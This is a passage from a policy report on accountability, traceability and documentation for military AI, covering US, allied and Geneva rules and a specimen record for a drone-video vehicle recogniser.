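Its definition of controllability comes closest to traceability: "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. Monitoring produces some records, but they need not show where the training data came from or why engineers chose a design. A missile could satisfy all four adjectives even if the officer who launches it does not know when it is likely to fail. The memorandum deals with understanding mainly through training. It orders a curriculum to teach "relevant personnel", a vague phrase repeated from 2020, about AI's capabilities and limitations.

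Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, materially modify an AI system on which US personnel depend. This requirement could help traceability a good deal. If a supplier could quietly update the drone's classifier, earlier test results and operators' experience might not apply to the version in use.

The memorandum also has a section headed "Accountability". It says that commanders and heads of agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations", which concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, and the privacy and civil liberties of Americans. The sentence does not establish who is responsible for a drone strike abroad.

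Readers have disagreed about the memorandum as a whole. EPIC, a privacy organisation, accuses it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees "a more cautious, custodial stance" than in Trump's first months back in office. There is some basis for both views. The memorandum requires rigorous testing and calls for officials to provide standard test methods, but it also orders them to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It rescinds President Biden's national security memorandum on AI and the associated guidance. It is weaker than Directive 3000.09 on traceability.

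But the directive may not last in its present form. NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, or by about 3 September 2026, followed by annual reviews. The update had to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the update might radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). In a letter to the department, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host US forces, and how the department would stop adversaries from manipulating weapons into attacking civilians or friendly troops.

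No public report of a new directive had appeared by 8 December 2026, about three months after the deadline. The department could have issued one without publicising it. A careful manager would therefore work from the January 2023 text and ask the department's policy office whether anything has replaced it.

### The Senate bills of June 2026

Several members of Congress tried to put the rules into statute before the directive changed. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, on 8 June. It would cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. Its definition of an autonomous weapon is broader than the directive's, because it includes a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets on its own, while the directive's includes only a weapon that can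 both select and engage them. The bill would clearly cover a recommendation feature inside a weapon, but it might not cover one in a stand-alone program, because it applies only to weapon systems and does not define that term.

The bill would require the Secretary to identify a "designated commander" as accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, "regardless of the degree to which artificial intelligence contributed". The commander would exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". This appears to close the responsibility gap by naming someone in advance.

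However, the bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. Read literally, this could be a four-star general who oversees thousands of drones and has never heard of the one that struck a bus. The company commander who launched it would know far more. Sparrow's objection to punishing an officer for a decision they did not control would apply especially strongly to the general. A general might be able to set sensible limits on a class of engagements if the class were small enough, but the bill does not specify how broad a class may be.

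Other clauses would also help the designated commander. Operators and designated commanders would review training every quarter so that they understood the system's limits. Operators would receive timely information on the quality and sufficiency of the data behind the system's outputs, something the directive's interface rules do not specifically require. A drone that lost its radio link would not be allowed to select and attack targets that no authorised operator had chosen.

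The bill is also more exact about records. It would require systems to keep target selection data, their decision logic and the actions of human operators in enough detail for someone to review compliance after an engagement. Decision logic is hard to record for a learned model, because the model version, image and score that a log can preserve do not explain the decision. The bill's explainability clause allows for this difficulty by calling for technology that relevant personnel can explain "to the greatest extent possible". It also limits those personnel to people with the necessary security clearance, which protects secrecy but could exclude an outside investigator. Schiff's bill would hold weapons to the AI principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, and the department would have to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect.

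The other main proposal came from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on defence spending and on the Armed Services Committee. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reported that their bill would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". This makes human control partly a precaution against unreliable machines. Someone who thinks a human must answer for every killing would want that control to remain however reliable the machine became.

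In July three House members, one of them a Republican, proposed a simpler check. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that their bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, for five years after enactment. Missile defence would be exempt. A commander who checked a drone's label against a scout's report would learn something about the target without having to understand the model. The check would take time, and a source produced without any AI may become hard to find as AI spreads through intelligence work.

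### What the defence bill took up

The annual defence authorisation bill offered the quickest way to make such rules law. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft largely followed the Coons-Reed bill. It would require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The weapons would also need records of target selection data and logic, a way for operators to intervene, and fail-safes that allow manual control. The draft would write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures and near misses, which could warn a commander about faults that another unit had already found. But it also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

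The draft also drew on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, whose amendment would write the 2023 directive into law. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that this would in effect override the update Trump had ordered. The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9, though Kelly voted against it, citing its cost among his reasons. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) called this the committee's first attempt to regulate military AI and autonomous weapons. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more freedom. According to Liang, it told the department to update its directive and consider many of the same issues.

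By 8 December none of this had become law. That day the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text, but its announcement did not list which AI provisions remained. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers had published versions and still had differences to settle. The House text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes sections on a test and evaluation repository and on autonomy in uncrewed ships. No heading in its procurement or research titles refers to human judgment over force, though such a provision could appear elsewhere in the bill. Until the President signs an act, the manager of the drone can treat these proposals only as requirements that may come.

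### A supplier's conditions

The dispute between the department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was partly about who may decide how the military uses AI. Anthropic's safeguards ruled out using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. Liang recounts that in February and March 2026 the company rejected contract changes that would have removed those safeguards, and the department took coercive action against it. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

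Courts have ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explained that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's October article *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

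The government has a reasonable concern about responsibility. If a supplier can block or alter a system during an operation, the commander does not fully control it, and voters did not choose the supplier. But a company may know better than its customer where its model fails. It may restrict use in autonomous weapons on moral grounds, or because the model is not reliable enough for the job. An "any lawful use" clause removes the restriction without making the model more reliable, so the department and its commanders take on a risk that the supplier would have refused.

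Congress could settle part of the question by setting the conditions itself. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) presented the Coons-Reed bill partly as a response to the department's attempts to "blacklist" companies over their safeguards. A statute would bind every supplier and programme, so a company would have less reason to write its own rules into a contract.

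### Speed and statute

Supporters of faster deployment have practical reasons for it. An enemy that changes its jamming every few weeks can make last year's software useless, and an outdated classifier may be more dangerous to civilians than its replacement. When Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, he said the war in Ukraine had shown the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Even the sponsors of the Coons-Reed bill accept much of this argument. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026) warns that failing to match Chinese and Russian investment could cost the United States a decisive advantage, and adds that speed needs "care".

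The new command would have powers like those of a military service and bring together drone programmes now scattered across the forces. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department planned to name its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working by October. The command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, dated 30 November, the Secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the legislation.

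The plan could leave a gap in the directive. Under the directive, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must test weapons, arrange legal reviews and certify operators' training. Combatant commanders' duties mostly concern use. If the new command bought its own drones, somebody would need to rewrite the directive or state clearly which service still had the buyer's duties. Otherwise the command and the service might each assume that the other had trained the commander.

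The main argument for a statute is that the executive can easily change its own policies. One memo gave a board power to waive non-statutory requirements, and five months later another ordered a new directive within 90 days. The board could not waive an act of Congress. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to use the fiscal 2027 bill to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. With a stable rule, commanders would not lose the training and records they rely on because a project had fallen behind schedule.

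Statutes are also slow to correct. If Congress wrote today's definition of an autonomous weapon into law, engineers might soon build something that fell outside it, and a badly drafted term such as "designated commander" could last for years. These problems are a weaker argument for having no statute than for having one that sets the duties to keep records and train commanders but leaves technical standards to the department.

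A law would also need people to carry it out. The Senate committee's draft would require the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to ensure that these weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. Liang points out that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

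## Finding the requirements that allies and international texts set

A British or Australian officer who uses American software is bound by the rules of their own government, not by the American directive. That government sets its rules within the law of war and may also have made commitments to its allies. These rules share much of their vocabulary with the American principles, but they differ on who must understand a system and who takes formal responsibility for it.

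### NATO's common baseline

NATO's members agreed six principles for military AI in 2021. The one headed "Explainability and Traceability" commits NATO and its members to AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures. Neither word in the heading appears in the text of the principle. The principle also doesn't specify who must understand the AI, which makes it vaguer than the American phrase "relevant personnel". A separate principle requires "clear human responsibility" but leaves members to decide who is responsible.

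Some thirty countries with different laws could hardly have agreed on much more. The strategy treats the principles as a baseline, and they do not override members' existing obligations. NATO set up a review board in 2022 to help members apply them (NATO, 2022). Commanders still have to consult national rules to learn what to ask about a particular system.

### Britain's long rulebook

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) turns the ministry's five AI principles into more than two hundred numbered paragraphs, which use "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones.

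The "Understanding" principle requires "relevant individuals" to have an appropriate understanding of an AI system and its outputs. To work out what that means, JSP 936 says project teams must identify every group that deals with the system and analyse how much each one needs to understand to act responsibly. This analysis, done properly, would show what the commander of a drone unit had to learn. The American principle does not require it.

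The ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain, in human terms, how a learning system reached a particular decision. It holds that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance" of the system, so testing should establish the overall risk. This position is close to Wood's view that a commander need only know when a system will work. It is less useful to an investigator who has to explain a single bad strike.

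JSP 936 sets strict requirements for many records. Staff must record the provenance of data from its collection until the AI ingests it. A model for real-world use must come with information about its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses, and operators must learn the conditions it was designed for. But the ministry admits that developers of learning systems often lose the ability to trace what the software does in detail back to what the whole system is supposed to do.

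Some of the clauses most useful to a commander are only recommendations. When AI advises an operator, the team "should" identify other sources of information to judge how much the AI influences the operator. A relevant expert "should" check outputs that support important or risky decisions. A manager short of time could keep every compulsory record and treat both steps as optional.

Who gives approval depends on how much ethical risk remains after safeguards. The ministry's main organisations can approve minor cases themselves, while the most serious go to the ministry's Second Permanent Under Secretary, a very senior civil servant, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Each main organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its executive board must submit an annual statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. According to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes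 report on responsible military AI*, every main organisation had appointed this officer by the time of the ministry's 2025 progress report.

Even requirements worded with "must" allow some flexibility. The covering note describes the rulebook as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot comply yet should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. They can also tailor requirements that do not suit their system, if they assess and manage the added risk.

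### Australia's named officials

The Australian Department of Defence's eleven-page *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) concentrates on who is accountable for a system. Each AI-enabled function needs an identifiable "Accountable Officer", who must document and accept its risks, limitations and controls. The role passes to someone else as a system moves from purchase into service. The outgoing officer must first explain the risks to the successor, and the department must have a record of the transfer.

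Australia's policy makes "all outcomes" attributable to an identifiable official. This is broader than the Pentagon's principle, which dropped "outcomes" in 2020. Formally, the policy leaves no responsibility gap, but Sparrow's objection still applies because an official can be held responsible for an outcome they could not have foreseen or prevented.

The Accountable Officer is also unlikely to be the person who orders a strike. The department's examples are people who buy and look after equipment, namely capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities. Everyone else, which would include the commander, remains accountable for their own decisions and contributions.

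Under the heading "Explainable", the policy requires the "function and relationship between inputs and outputs" to be traceable. A simple log is enough if this means that an auditor can match each label to the image that produced it, but many learned models would fail if it means that someone must be able to show why the image produced the label.

| | NATO principles | UK, JSP 936 | Australian policy |
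|---|---|---|---|
| Who must understand what | Names nobody; the AI must be "appropriately understandable" | "Relevant individuals" must understand the system and its outputs | Staff must use "informed judgement"; users need training to match the risk |
| What staff must record | Nothing specific | Origins of data, weaknesses of models, decisions about risk | Risks, limits and controls; transfers and delegations |
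| Who signs | Names nobody | Managers, senior officials or ministers, depending on the risk | The Accountable Officer at each stage |
| Whether it binds | As a political commitment by governments | "Must" clauses bind ministry staff, who can tailor them | As departmental policy, which the department can revise |

None of these texts gives a commander a right to see a system's records. JSP 936 comes closest. For high-risk AI-assisted products, it recommends that whoever owns the risk of a decision receive relevant information about how developers built and tested the AI.

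### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The Australian policy implements three international texts, none of them legally binding. One is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It extends much of the American traceability principle to other countries. States that endorse it agree that the relevant people in their armed forces and defence ministries should be able to examine and audit how developers built military AI, including the data they used, the way they designed it and the records they kept. They also agree to train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to judge when to use it.

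The Declaration's words about approving use are valuable because they plainly cover a commander who never touches the software. The British and American wording covers "relevant" people, which may not include such a commander. But the Declaration provides for no inspection or penalty, so a government could endorse it without training anyone.

It is unclear whether the United States still supports the Declaration. It dates from the Biden administration, and President Trump has since rescinded Biden's separate memorandum on AI and national security. But the Declaration is a set of voluntary norms, which Trump's diplomats still prefer to a treaty.

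The other two texts come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first summit, in The Hague in 2023, produced a Call to Action, and the second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action. According to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, more than 60 countries signed the Blueprint. The United States was among them, while China, which had endorsed the Hague text, abstained.

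Support has since fallen, with fewer governments willing to endorse a text on carrying out the principles than the principles themselves. The third summit, held five months late in La Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, was meant to turn the agreed principles into action, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). CIGI counted only 35 signatories to the resulting Pathways to Action among the 85 participating countries, and the United States and China did not sign.

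### The Geneva draft

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. Its Group of Governmental Experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group works by consensus, so any one government can block a text.

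The GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) entered its final year with the *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, as its draft. This draft does not contain the words "traceability", "explainability" or "predictability", which an earlier version included. Article 36 (2025), a campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, listed predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability among the elements worth keeping in February 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* of early 2026, some participants in informal talks noticed that agreed language was missing. In March, Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaigners, asked the experts to restore it.

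The draft does keep part of what predictability was meant to secure. It prohibits using a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. States should also ensure that those responsible for using a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, through restrictions on matters such as target types, duration, area and the number of attacks. An officer who did not know what a weapon would do in a town could not lawfully use it there. These provisions address the officer's decision more directly than a requirement of "predictability" would.

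The draft addresses understanding mainly through testing and training. Under the draft, states should test weapons realistically, instruct operators and the chain of command, and provide understandable controls. Nearly all of these clauses use "should".

The language on accountability is firmer. States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States "must" ensure individual accountability and have effective internal ways to investigate possible violations. But no clause requires a weapon to keep a log. The practical reason to put traceability back is that an investigator might otherwise have a clear duty to find out who was at fault but no data to do it with.

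Campaigners want meaningful human control over weapons as well as records. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots argued that meaningful accountability is impossible without such control. It welcomed the clauses on interfaces and training because they help users understand how a system functions, which it regards as part of that control.

The draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without human intervention, so it excludes software that only recommends a target to a person.

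The experts adopted a revised text by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, contains a summary by the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. He described risk-reduction measures based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. He also mentioned measures on responsibility and accountability, but did not mention traceability or explainability. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

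In den Bosch had also clarified that a specific group of targets includes a particular formation identified by the people planning an attack, but not a class of targets from which the weapon itself selects objects. A weapon sent against such a class therefore still counts as autonomous. The American directive makes a similar distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

Turkey joined the consensus conditionally. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate insisted hours before the adoption that even clauses containing "must" reflected only each state's existing obligations. The delegate also denied that the report could require anyone to share source code or training data. Turkey is a NATO member that makes its own drones, and a partner that bought one could not cite the Geneva text to demand its data.

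### What the Review Conference decided

The full membership of the CCW began considering the report in Geneva on 16 November. States wanting binding rules had some reason for optimism. A United Nations resolution in late October had received 163 votes, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028* (2026), and the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the issue had proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years.

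The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts will instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide later whether it should be binding.

Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), an account in a newsletter on the laws of war, reports that the wording weakened over two days. By Thursday evening delegates had put the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared. Around two in the morning the text on the screen would have had states "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions", but both phrases were gone by half past three.

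Russia reportedly objected to each of them, and its head of delegation reportedly lacked instructions to accept any negotiations. In September Russia had accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The legal news service Jurist reported that the United States wanted voluntary norms rather than immediate treaty prohibitions.

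Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They and most of the governments taking part argued that existing law was not written for automated targeting. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's midweek count, which Jurist notes includes states that are only open to negotiating such an instrument.

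The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate. In August the ICRC's *Working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) had described the draft as a sufficient basis for a treaty, though it also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots criticised the new mandate as diluted. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward" and pointed out that consensus had ruled out anything stronger.

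The Swiss defence has some merit, since Russia and the United States have agreed to keep working on a text that contains real limits. But either of them can block its adoption in 2028, and until then the Geneva elements add nothing to an officer's legal duties. Løvold concluded that governments serious about binding rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. A treaty made outside the CCW would not need Russian or American consent, but it would bind them only if they joined.

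### What Trump and Xi left unwritten

That same month, President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's November report *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

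Without a written text, neither government has committed itself to a definition of "involved". An officer who approves three hundred recommendations in a shift is involved in each of them. An officer who sets a drone's search area and then stops monitoring it is arguably involved in what it does. Even a written promise in Bessent's words would not have required either officer to understand the system.

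### An ally's recommendation

All these texts leave a practical problem unresolved, which is that coalition members share targets more readily than records. A scenario published on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, illustrates the problem well. A slightly altered version follows.

An Australian major is on duty in a coalition operations centre when an ally's software recommends an attack on a lorry, with a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff, whom the major has never met, have spent sixteen hours piecing together the lorry's movements. The major has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the Australian legal officer. The system's training data, test reports and logs are on a network that the major cannot access.

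The major remains responsible for distinction, proportionality and precaution, no matter who built the software. The ally can supply facts and opinions, but its approval does not make an Australian decision lawful. The major also needs authority under Australian rules of engagement, which may be narrower than the ally's. In The Cove's version, the commander has to ask over the radio, under time pressure, whose standard applies.

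Under the March 2026 policy, the major is accountable for their own contribution and must use informed judgement and care. The Accountable Officer, rather than the major, must accept and document the system's risks. If Australia has formally adopted the ally's tool, there should be such an officer, and the major should have had training. If the recommendation simply appears on a shared screen, there may be no Australian official in that role. The policy has no clause on systems that belong to an ally.

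A British officer would have more protection under written policy. Before British forces use foreign AI, JSP 936 requires their Responsible AI Senior Officer, usually through local delegates, to be satisfied that it meets British policy and to have a statement of ethical assurance. The duty is weaker when Britain shares its own AI with a partner. The senior officer then only "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, about how the partner will use it.

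Opening the records at 02:47 would not help the major much, because nobody can study a test report in ninety seconds. The major needed a short briefing weeks earlier on where the ally had tested the software, which vehicles it confused and which version was running. An ally could provide that without handing over source code. Where secrecy prevents full access, JSP 936 similarly recommends finding another way to reach a sufficient understanding. Without such a briefing, the major cannot tell how often a score of 0.94 is wrong in this valley.

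The most useful remaining check is on the lorry itself. The Cove proposes five questions for the legal officer to ask, beginning with whether the coalition can identify a lawful target from evidence independent of the AI. Thirty seconds for all five leaves about six seconds each, so the staff would have to prepare most of the answers in advance. If the ally's analysts began watching the lorry because the same software had flagged it, or relied on the same video, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

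The amount of checking the law requires depends on what is feasible. If the lorry is about to fire rockets at a coalition base, the major may have to act on less information than they would like. If it is only driving along a road, they can probably keep watching it and let the ninety seconds run out. Additional Protocol I, which binds Australia, requires attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian to treat them as one. A writer in The Cove who has worked in such a room reminds officers that they "can say no".

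Whatever the major decides, they can have someone record the score, the model's version, the evidence they checked and the legal advice. The Cove suggests reading several of these details aloud before a strike so that the commander acknowledges each one. This record would help an Australian inquiry judge the major's decision, but the inquiry would still have to ask the ally why the software picked out that lorry.

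## Documenting data, design and changes

An ally can explain why its software picked out a lorry only if someone recorded how the developers built the software. Much of that knowledge is soon lost because engineers change jobs, companies delete old model files, and after a year hardly anyone remembers why the team rejected a dataset. Traceability therefore depends on developers keeping a record as they work.

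Suppose a company has built a vehicle recogniser for an army. The software runs on a computer in a ground station and analyses video from surveillance drones. It draws a box around each vehicle and scores it from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles the military vehicles in the training data. It labels a vehicle "military" if the score is 0.80 or more and "civilian" if it is lower. It recommends the vehicles it labels "military" to an analyst, who decides whether to nominate any of them as targets. The software carries no weapon and cannot order an attack, so it is a decision-support system. Analysts complained that version 2.2 missed vehicles in snow, so the company has trained version 2.3 with new winter images.

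### What goes into the record

The team should document the intended use and its limits before it collects any images. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* is a checklist in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, an online collection of questions and templates. In it, the CDAO asks teams to set the bounds of a system's intended use and to identify the senior people accountable for its ethical, legal and safety risks. For the recogniser, the limits might be daylight, open country and a maximum altitude. If a unit later uses it at night, an investigator can tell at once that the unit exceeded those limits.

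CDAO guidance calls for documenting where the data came from, why it was collected, who collected and labelled it, and how it was later modified. Under CDAO's data analysis questions, the team also has to consider whether it has too few examples of some classes, whether the data is out of date and whether anyone can establish the true label. Staff on an army training area know what every vehicle is, but someone labelling video from a war zone may be guessing from a vehicle's shape, and the model will learn the guess. The record should therefore include the labellers' instructions, such as whether a pickup carrying soldiers counts as military, and how the team settled disagreements.

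Documentation should have a separate entry for gaps in the data. In an April 2026 paper on AI in warfare, the advocacy group ARI warns that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would perform poorly in Russia or Germany. A list of the places in a dataset helps readers notice this kind of problem only if they think to ask which places are missing.

Each design decision needs a reason, an owner and a note of the alternatives. For example, the recogniser's threshold is set at 0.80. A lower threshold would find more military vehicles but would also mark more civilian ones as military. The US standards agency NIST advises developers to document how they selected their metrics, including the ones they considered but did not use. Otherwise a team could try five metrics and report only the most flattering one, without recording the other four.

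The training settings include the version of the training code, the weights the model started from, the number of passes through the data and the random seed, which fixes the order of the shuffled examples. With these and the original images, engineers can usually train a nearly identical model. The team should also record the finished model file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the file on a ground station produces a different hash, it is not the file the engineers tested.

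After training, the team records the results and conditions of each test, and any known failures. Each approver gives their name, the date, exactly what they approved and on what conditions. CDAO's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire* extends this to work after delivery, such as sorting through incident reports and monitoring for harm, so that each task has an owner. Every later change needs an entry that gives the reason for it and lists the tests the team repeated.

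A full record can run to hundreds of pages, so developers summarise it in model cards and in data cards, which resemble the datasheets that the Defense Innovation Board recommended in 2019. *Responsible AI* (2022), a set of training slides from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, recommends both as ways to meet the Traceable principle but warns that more transparency can add complexity. CDAO's *Appendix 10. Data and Model Card Templates and Guidance* supplies templates and a table showing which roles should provide which fields of the data card. Dividing the work makes sense because an engineer knows the training settings, while an analyst is more likely to know what the video looks like in poor conditions.

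### A specimen record for version 2.3

A shortened record for the new version of the recogniser might look like this:

| Entry | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Recommend military vehicles in daylight drone video to a trained analyst |
| Limits | Below 3,000 metres, over open country and villages; not for night video, large towns or identifying people |
| Reason for change | Analysts reported 41 missed vehicles in snow last winter |
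| Training data | 240,000 images from version 2.2, plus 18,000 winter images from two army training areas, each showing one vehicle |
| Labels | Training-area staff supplied the vehicle types; two contractors drew the boxes |
| Known gaps | Winter images show 16,200 military and 1,800 civilian vehicles; no buses or farm vehicles in snow |
| Design decision | Keep the threshold at 0.80, because 0.86 missed too many military vehicles. Owner: H. Lindqvist, lead engineer |
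| Training settings | Started from the weights of 2.2; 12 passes; seed 4417; file hash begins 9c1e |
| Known failures | Marks some snow-covered civilian lorries as military |
| Approval | Lt Col R. Ives, programme manager, 12 November 2026. In snow, a source other than the recogniser must confirm each vehicle it marks as military |
| Later changes | None |

The team also needs a traceability matrix that links each requirement to a test, an approver and the part of the design meant to meet it. The CDAO checklist recommends a matrix for tracking model versions and test results. Adding the approver and the relevant part of the design makes it easier to see who has to act when a test fails.

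| Requirement | Design element | Test of 2.3 | Result | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find at least 90% of military vehicles in snow | New winter images | 500 military vehicles in snow | Found 460 (92%); version 2.2 found 385 | M. Brandt, test lead |
| Mark no more than 5% of civilian vehicles in snow as military | Threshold of 0.80 | 400 civilian vehicles in snow | Marked 24 (6%); version 2.2 marked 12 | Lt Col Ives, with a condition |
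| Match version 2.2 without snow | Older images kept in training | 900 vehicles without snow | 838 correct; version 2.2 had 839 | M. Brandt |
| Warn the analyst above 3,000 metres | Altitude warning on screen | None since version 2.2 | None | Blank |

An auditor can use these two tables to find a possible cause of the errors without examining the model itself. Nine out of ten vehicles in the new winter images are military, so the model may have learned to treat snow on a vehicle as a sign that the vehicle is military. That would fit the doubling of civilian errors from 12 to 24. The tables don't prove this explanation, but engineers could test it next, perhaps by retraining the model with more images of civilian vehicles in snow.

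The auditor can also see that version 2.3 failed a requirement and that Lieutenant Colonel Ives knowingly accepted the failure, subject to a condition. A blank space in the matrix clearly shows that nobody has tested the altitude warning in the new version. The auditor could more easily miss that no entry gives the source of the winter test images. If they came from the same two training areas as the training images, the 92% score may overstate how well the model would perform in a valley outside those areas.

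Leaving out even one row could mislead readers or make a problem harder to investigate. If the company had reported only overall accuracy in snow, readers would see that version 2.2 labelled 773 of the 900 vehicles correctly (86%) and version 2.3 labelled 836 (93%). They would conclude that the update was safer in every respect, although it labels civilian vehicles as military twice as often as version 2.2 does. Without the entry on gaps, an engineer would have to count the vehicles in 18,000 images to discover the imbalance. Without the approval entry, an inquiry could not establish whether Ives had known about the failed test.

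Even the complete record does not show why the recogniser gave a particular lorry a score of 0.83. It is also far too long for most commanders. An officer planning a winter operation mainly needs the limits, the known failure and the condition that Ives attached, which fill about a quarter of a page.

### Which official tools are still in use

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys prototypes from commercial companies, produced the earliest of these tools. In November 2021 it published responsible AI guidelines with worksheets for planning, development and deployment. A spokesperson called them "highly prescriptive and rooted in action" in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021). The guidelines include a check that new data has not made a system perform worse. The snow-free test in the specimen record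 has the same purpose.

Eleven companies tried the worksheets in 2022. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* reports that some were unsure whether the guidelines were law. The guidelines were not law, but a contract could require a company to complete the worksheets. DIU also pointed out that a successful process means the team has found and documented the problems, not necessarily that it has solved them all.

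The CDAO then built the Responsible AI Toolkit partly from these worksheets, according to the briefing *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*. The toolkit was meant partly to help programmes show the officials who review autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 that a system is consistent with the AI principles. In December 2025 the CDAO's *Responsible AI* page still offered the toolkit, along with a version for generative AI. The worksheets therefore survive at least as part of the toolkit, but it is unclear whether DIU still asks companies to complete the originals.

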